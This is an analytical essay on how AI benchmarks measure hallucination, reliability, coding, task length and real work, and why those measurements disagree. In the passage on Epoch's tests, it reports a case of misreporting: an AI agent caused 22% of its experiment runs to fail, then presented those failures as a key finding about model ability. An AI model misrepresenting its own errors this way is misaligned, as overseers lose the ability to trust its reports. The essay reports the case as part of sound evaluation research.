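Jackson and colleagues also compared the net scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests that then included coding, mathematics, science and tool use. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but had poor net scores. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores well below frontier models on most tests, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. They conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict a model's factual knowledge or hallucination rate.

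Their examples show that the link is loose, but they include no correlation coefficient, and a few exceptions are compatible with a fairly strong trend. Among open models, accuracy rose with size, as it did in Li's tests of obscure facts, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less often.

The number of facts a model can recall is of little use for predicting what it does with the questions it can't answer. In the results that Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026 for more than 200 model settings, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B each got about 8% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 42% and 99%. Among the ten most accurate settings, the rate ranged from 50% to 92%.

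AA-Omniscience is also now part of the Intelligence Index, so newer charts that plot its net score against the index partly compare the benchmark with itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% comes from how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. The launch comparison doesn't have this problem, because the index did not yet include the benchmark.

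### Changes during 2026

The table shows the leaders on each measure at four dates. The December results come from a new version of the benchmark and are not comparable with the rest.

| Date | Version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
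| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% |

Some of the improvement came from guessing less. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the benchmark's launch, despite a very high hallucination rate. In the March results, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had about the same accuracy, 55.3% against 55.9%. But its hallucination rate was 50% instead of 91%, and this alone raised the net score from 16 to 33. Google evidently got the model to decline far more of the questions it would have answered wrongly, while losing almost none of its right answers.

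By contrast, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 in April with the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of 20. It was therefore wrong on 37% of all questions, or about 86% of those it did not get right.

Anthropic's gains came mainly from knowledge. When Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record to the model's accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. Part of the result came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 9% of the benchmark's questions because Anthropic's software sends it requests that the safety filters flag.

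Fable 5.1 followed in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These changes offset each other, leaving the net score at about 43. The new model could accurately be described as both the most knowledgeable yet tested and more prone to hallucination than the last one. In the same month, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra just ahead with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was not among the three highest, so it must have taken the lead by giving fewer wrong answers.

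### The position in December 2026

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than they did before, although the models have not changed.

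The rise from 44 in September to 67 in December therefore does not measure progress. Fable 5.2 may have improved on Fable 5.1 by more than the difference between these scores, since it earned its 67 on a version of the test set on which most models score lower. Measuring the improvement would require results for both models on the same version.

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. These two figures show how often it is wrong:

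1. It answers 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrongly.
2. It fails to get 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions right.
3. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%.

The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Even at the low end, the most accurate model in the test gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. But a user who asks it a question from this set has only about a one in eight chance of getting a false answer. Quoting the 57% without explaining it therefore makes the model sound far less reliable than it is, though the 79% alone doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer when it should decline.

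Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. Even if it had answered no questions correctly, it would have given false answers to only about 4% of them. This low rate comes at the expense of correct answers. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, which means it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

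Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, as in the earlier calculation of when guessing is worthwhile. Suppose Carbon gets 60% of the questions right and is wrong on about 1.6% of all questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon about 58. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2 scores 43 and Carbon about 55. A lawyer checking citations might reasonably prefer Carbon, and someone collecting ideas to verify later might prefer Fable 5.2.

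Artificial Analysis also checked whether the questions it publishes are representative of those it keeps private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the public sample is representative, but weaker evidence that no model has memorised the published answers, because the check was done at the launch of version 1.1, when developers had had little time to train on them.

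### Coding skill and facts about programming

The benchmark's software-engineering questions test factual knowledge about code. One is which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first let programmers pass an empty list to a particular argument of a curve-fitting function. Another is which option of the Python interpreter has the same effect as setting the variable `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX`. A programmer could use both features for years without knowing the answer to the first, and could look up the answer to the second in seconds.

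The gap within a single model that writes code more reliably than it recalls facts is easy to confuse with the question of whether, across models, better coders also recall more facts. Every model could have a large gap even if coding skill and factual recall were perfectly correlated across models, just as every student in a class could do better in mathematics than in history while the best mathematicians were also the best historians.

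Benchmark scores are a poor way to measure the gap between one model's coding skill and its factual accuracy, because the people who write a benchmark decide how hard it is. Artificial Analysis, for example, removes questions that most models can answer. In September, Fable 5.1 completed 91.4% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and answered 67.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, a gap of 24 points in favour of code. But it scored only 62.0% on SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, so on that comparison it recalls facts better than it codes. A fairer test would ask each model, without tools, to write programs with a set of libraries and to state facts about the same libraries.

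The most direct evidence on the correlation across models would come from comparing coding scores with results on the software-engineering questions alone. Artificial Analysis charts these results by programming language, but it colours each model relative to the best and worst in that language, which shows a ranking and not how much factual knowledge each model has. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in software engineering, law and the humanities, so its lead in programming facts may have had more to do with how rarely it guessed than with how well it coded.

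Results for the whole benchmark give some further evidence. The table combines the March figures with the scores that Sharma and colleagues listed for four of their coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python bug reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Accuracy on facts | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 46% | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 40% | 46% | 12 |
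| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 34% | 65% | −8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 17% | 26% | −4 |

The four models rank in the same order on coding and factual accuracy, but their scores span about 6 points on coding and 29 on facts, and the weakest coder has the lowest hallucination rate. Four models, three of them from one company, cannot establish a correlation, and the two sets of tests may have used different reasoning settings. The pattern still fits the evidence that larger models both code better and store more facts, while developers set the tendency to guess separately.

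OpenAI's Codex models allow a closer comparison because they are its general models adapted for coding. If training for code damaged recall or encouraged guessing, the Codex models should do worse than the originals.

| Generation | Accuracy, general → Codex | Hallucination rate, general → Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 40.7% → 38.7% | 82% → 74% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 37.6% → 39.2% | 51% → 74% |
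| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 43.8% → 40.7% | 80% → 73% |

The coding versions recalled about as many facts as the general ones, to within about 3 points. They guessed somewhat less in two generations and much more in the other. Adapting a model for code therefore seems to have no consistent effect on factual reliability, at least at OpenAI. General models are also trained on a lot of code, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the code training that both versions share.

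Gains in coding have sometimes come with a lower hallucination rate and sometimes with a higher one. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in both agentic coding and knowledge, while its hallucination rate fell sharply. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 shared first place on an index of coding agents, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The true rate may be higher, since Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5 an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 at its maximum setting, which implies a rate of about 60%. Even so, its net score was 7 points better than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

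### Objections to the scores

The more a model knows, the fewer questions its hallucination rate covers, and those questions are probably harder. Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. A later version learns the answers to the 30 questions the first one declined and is otherwise unchanged. It now gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%, even though it gives no more false answers than before and is plainly more useful.

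This accounts for part of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was wrong on 22.0% of all questions. If Fable 5.1 had been wrong on the same share, its higher accuracy would still have raised the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 67.1%. The remaining 5.5 points of the increase reflect a real decline, since Fable 5.1 was wrong on 23.8% of all questions. The share of all questions answered wrongly doesn't have this problem, so it is a better measure for comparing models with different accuracy.

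A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it hardly answers anything. In September, the lowest recorded rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that size can store few obscure facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question. On the Intelligence Index, a model that declined every question would get all 5 percentage points reserved for not hallucinating.

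The net score has a milder form of the same weakness, because a model that abstains on every question scores zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a zero would have placed fourth out of 36 at launch. In March 2026 it would still have beaten more than nine in ten of the listed settings. No model in the launch test came close to abstaining on everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The objection also matters much less at the top of the table now that the leader scores 67.

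Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, beating one that always declined. But the lower penalty would also reward guessing whenever a model's confidence was above one third, rather than one half as under the present rule.

Another difficulty is that the prompt does not specify how much better it is to decline than to give a wrong answer. A model that is 60% sure should answer under the net score, but it would decline if it read the instruction cautiously. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect how they interpret this instruction rather than how well they judge their own knowledge. Stating the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove this ambiguity.

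The questions are also narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. They are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British. GPT-5 wrote the original set, which could favour related models if GPT-5's phrasing is easier for them to process. However, GPT-5's result at launch gives little sign of a large advantage.

### Asking the same question every day

In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that the net scores of a sample of models hardly changed over ten repetitions. But individual answers can vary even when the average is stable. If a model had an even chance of getting each of 3,000 questions right, its accuracy would fall between 48% and 52% on almost every run, yet it would get any particular question wrong about half the time. A user who asked a question only once couldn't see this variation.

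For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Human graders, rather than another model, scored the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

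Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, the chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

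AA-Omniscience would miss most of these faults. Its questions each have one short answer, and few depend on recent events, but the right answer to a question about asylum support can change when government policy changes. An answer about voter ID can also be true of England but mislead a reader in Scotland. A grader who compares a name or number with a stored reference has no reason to notice that the answer doesn't say where it applies.

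Full Fact's 22 questions cannot rank chatbots as precisely as a test with thousands can. A chatbot's answer may also change from day to day for reasons such as random sampling, an update to the model or a change in the web pages it finds. Repeating each question many times on the same day, with the model and its sources held fixed, would isolate the effect of sampling.

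## Why tests of answers, tasks and whole jobs disagree

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a test of easy questions and on a benchmark of professional tasks. It roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on a general index of AI ability, and finished 17 points behind it on tasks from the everyday work of a research group. All four results can be right, because the tests grade different things and combine the grades differently.

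### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

AA-Omniscience grades one answer to each question, and Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how many easy questions models get right every time. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, started from social-media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They sorted the mistakes into narrow skills and wrote new questions for each skill. In one question, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

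The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues scored the families in two ways. The lenient score requires a model to succeed at least once in four tries, while the strict score requires it to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and related versions of the question. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and had a lenient score of 100%, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

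A few errors can cause a drop this large. Suppose a model answers each of the 544 prompts once and gets 11 wrong, for an accuracy of 98%. If each error is in a different family, only 125 of the 136 families, or 92%, are free of errors.

The lenient and strict scores also depend on whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. The table compares two imaginary models that are each right half the time.

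| | One attempt | At least once in four | All four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every question | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always right on half the questions, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first model is better for a mathematician who can check every attempt with Lean, because one valid proof is enough. Someone who has no checker and needs the same task done every night should choose the second, as long as it can do that task.

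Lenient scoring can also hide large differences between models by pushing their scores close to the maximum. Kelly and colleagues charted twelve models that all scored between 98.5% and 100% under lenient scoring, but between 18.6% and 92.4% under strict scoring. Similarly, six coding agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python bug reports, while their scores in esoteric languages spanned 88 points.

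The 92.4% probably understates how reliable GPT-6.2 Astra is on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. They found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Users who send only text should therefore see fewer errors.

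### Programs that have to pass hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified grades each bug fix with hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

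These faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose that 10 tests out of 100 accept only the exact fix the project adopted, perhaps because they check for an error message that isn't in the bug report. A very good programmer who had never seen the project would struggle to score above 90, but a model that had memorised the fixes could score 100. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect better memory of these projects rather than better programming.

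Leaks are hard to prevent in a benchmark like this because its bug reports and fixes come from public projects. Faulty tests are easier to repair, but someone skilled has to read each test and work out which correct programs it would reject, and even then the benchmark would still contain the leaked problems.

### Tasks measured by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at this figure:

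1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

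The figure for frontier models was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace that employee for three days.

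Time-horizon estimates can also hit a ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the task set, which contained few very long tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

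A new set of tasks solves this problem but makes old and new figures harder to compare. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. The figures changed somewhat, but most stayed within the earlier margins of error. Some of the difference between 12 and 27 hours could therefore come from the change in tasks.

Increasing task length by the same multiple can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling on METR's chart can hide how much harder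 progress was in some periods than in others.

### Errors that multiply

Errors compound over long tasks, as they did on the long paths through grid maps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes them 90% of the time. The two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but more than 50 points apart on a test of the whole task.

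The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of which tasks a model with a 27-hour time horizon can complete with better than even odds. If a fatal error is equally likely at any moment in a task, the chance of success halves with every 27 hours of task length. It is 80% for tasks of about 9 hours and 99% only for tasks of about 23 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because measuring those would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

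However, errors are not independent in practice. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64. GPT-5's errors therefore came largely from particular tasks it could not do, and rerunning it on those would not have helped.

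An agent can also keep errors from compounding by correcting them. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of its steps. If it repairs no errors, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. If it finds and repairs half of them, the chance is 61%. If it repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance is 90%.

An agent can correct its own error only if something reveals it, such as a failed test or a message from the interpreter, and the agent traces it to the right step. The agent also needs enough time to fix the error without breaking anything else, and it must find the error before doing something it cannot undo. Programming often meets these conditions, because an agent can restore an old version of a file and run the tests again. But an agent that sends a customer the wrong invoice can't take it back, and an error that no check reveals stays in the work however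 many steps follow.

Better self-correction seems to account for much of the growth in time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the increase mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Models that once repeated a failing command can now try something else.

### Changes that a maintainer would accept

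A code change can pass every hidden test and still duplicate a function that the project already has, or alter files that have nothing to do with the bug. Maintainers reject such changes because they will have to work with the code for years.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched a benchmark in October 2026 that takes this into account. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

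Older models had scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks use different problems, and FrontierCode's may be harder, so the 30-point gap between the scores can't be read as the share of working programs that a maintainer would reject. A fair comparison would grade the same programs in both ways. METR did this kind of comparison in follow-up work and reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. It is therefore fairly clear that grading the whole work lowers scores, but not by how much on FrontierCode.

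### The everyday work of a research group

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models some of the tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders used a list of requirements that they would also apply to a human employee's work. A model that met all of them could take over the task. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

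They repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model can meet an average of 82% of the requirements in a set of tasks and still finish none of them, because a task counts as finished only if every requirement is met. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one. If its failures are independent, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. The incomplete work may still be useful to a client who can fix the missing parts, but not to one who wants to send it straight to a customer.

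The zero also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator drops each task once models can do it, the score on the remaining tasks will always be low, even if automation spreads through the organisation.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Self-correction should have caught this error, since the agent could see the empty answers, but it misinterpreted them. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, put so much information into a graph that readers would have had trouble following it.

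In November, Hong found that models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better work by people. An agent that does this will have trouble improving an ordinary piece of work because it does not detect the flaws. More checks would not help if the agent itself judges the results.

Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation with its own house style, so they are weak evidence about jobs in other fields. But they test skills that most benchmarks leave out, such as finding the relevant background and deciding when work is good enough.

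### Averages that hide what a model is good at

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Models with similar overall scores can have opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous generation of models.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
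|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead came partly from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. A software company that bought the model with the higher overall score would have got the one that did worse on software engineering. The differences are small, so the company might reasonably have chosen on other grounds, such as price.

A benchmark's average score depends on which tasks its designers include. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. It leaves out government and real estate because its designers want to measure the fields where the best models will be most valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering.

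If the eleven fields counted equally, a model that trailed a rival by 22 points in software engineering could match its overall score by leading by 2.2 points in each of the other ten. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other benchmarks do. Their own choice makes sense for predicting who will pay for an expensive model, but it would give a government office little guidance.

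### From more code to more software

Companies care about what reaches their customers, and writing more code does not guarantee that more reaches them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the developers were apparently not just submitting careless work.

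But the developers knew that their employer wanted more output, and they could have raised the number of pull requests by splitting large changes into smaller ones. The stable share of reversals does not rule this out, because small changes are no more likely to need reversing than large ones. The study is good evidence that the developers submitted more changes without an obvious loss of quality, but weaker evidence that the firm's products improved twice as fast.

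Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A gap this large can arise even if every extra line of code is useful. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which programmers spend 36 writing code and their colleagues spend 64 deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and testing the product. A 180% rise makes coding 2.8 times as fast, so the 36 hours shrink to about 13. The release still takes 77 hours, so the team can make only 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56%.

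The example doesn't prove that review and planning caused the gap. Developers may also have used AI to write code that nobody released, or to try ideas they later dropped. Downloads also depend on demand, so doubling the number of apps won't double the number of users if people have no time for them. None of these explanations implies that the coding benchmarks mismeasured what the models can do.

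### Checkable and open-ended work

Most of the disagreement between tests comes from the choice of tasks. Test designers favour tasks that a program can grade, since people are slow and expensive graders, and developers favour the same tasks for training. METR's original tasks all involved software engineering or research, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in other areas, such as self-driving and general computer use. The trends were similar, but the time horizons were very different. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

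*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. One plausible cause is that verifiable rewards, which have driven progress in coding and mathematics, are harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

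Some of METR's own results support this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

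Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as those that are easy to score. This is consistent with the claim of a growing gap. If the success rate rose from 50% to 90% on easy-to-score tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard-to-score ones, the gap would widen from 40 percentage points to 60. The ratio between the two rates would fall from five to three, however, so by that measure the gap would narrow.

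A pass mark can also hide progress. If the models' proposed evaluations improved from hopeless to nearly useful, METR's staff would still count zero useful ones. Epoch grades each requirement separately, which makes such changes easier to detect. Between October and November, the average score of Anthropic's best model in Epoch's tests rose from 65% to 82%, while that of OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%. If the tasks and requirements stayed much the same, Anthropic's best model improved rapidly on fairly open-ended work and OpenAI's did not improve, so the size of the gap may depend on the developer.

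There is strong evidence that models are currently better at checkable tasks, since Hong and colleagues found the same pattern within a single set of tasks. It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. To find out, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to successive models and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The answer matters for forecasts, because a model that learns good judgement from practice on code would need no separate training for it.

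Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. The modest rise in software releases fits this argument, as does Hong and colleagues' expectation that AI's economic impact will jump as models cross the threshold for one task after another. Until a model crosses the threshold for a task, someone still has to check and repair everything it produces.

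### Reading the scores for one intended use

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs overnight, with a maintainer reviewing each fix in the morning. A score for merged changes, such as FrontierCode's, is closer to this use than a score for easy questions or an index that includes mathematics. The company should also check that the score comes from one attempt per bug, with the agent software and reasoning setting it plans to use. A two-point lead on a benchmark where every model scores above 95% should count for very little.

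The company then has to compare the score with the cost of reviewing. If a developer needs h hours to fix a bug, a review takes r hours, and the developer starts again whenever the review fails, each bug takes an average of r + (1 − p)h hours, where p is the share of fixes that pass. This is less than h only if

p > r/h.

Suppose a bug would take a person four hours to fix, and reviewing an agent's fix takes one hour. Using the agent saves time on average if more than 25% of its fixes are acceptable. If the review takes three hours, more than 75% must be acceptable. An agent that succeeds 49% of the time would therefore save time in the first case but lose time in the second.

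The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad fix. If a business wants to process 1,000 invoices a night with no reviewer, an agent that is right 98% of the time would still get about 20 of them wrong. The business should look for tests that require success every time, and for evidence that the agent can stop and ask when an invoice is unusual.

Either company would learn more from a trial on its own recent work, which no model can have seen in training. But such trials are often too small to establish high reliability. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is about 6% after 50 tasks and 1% after 300.
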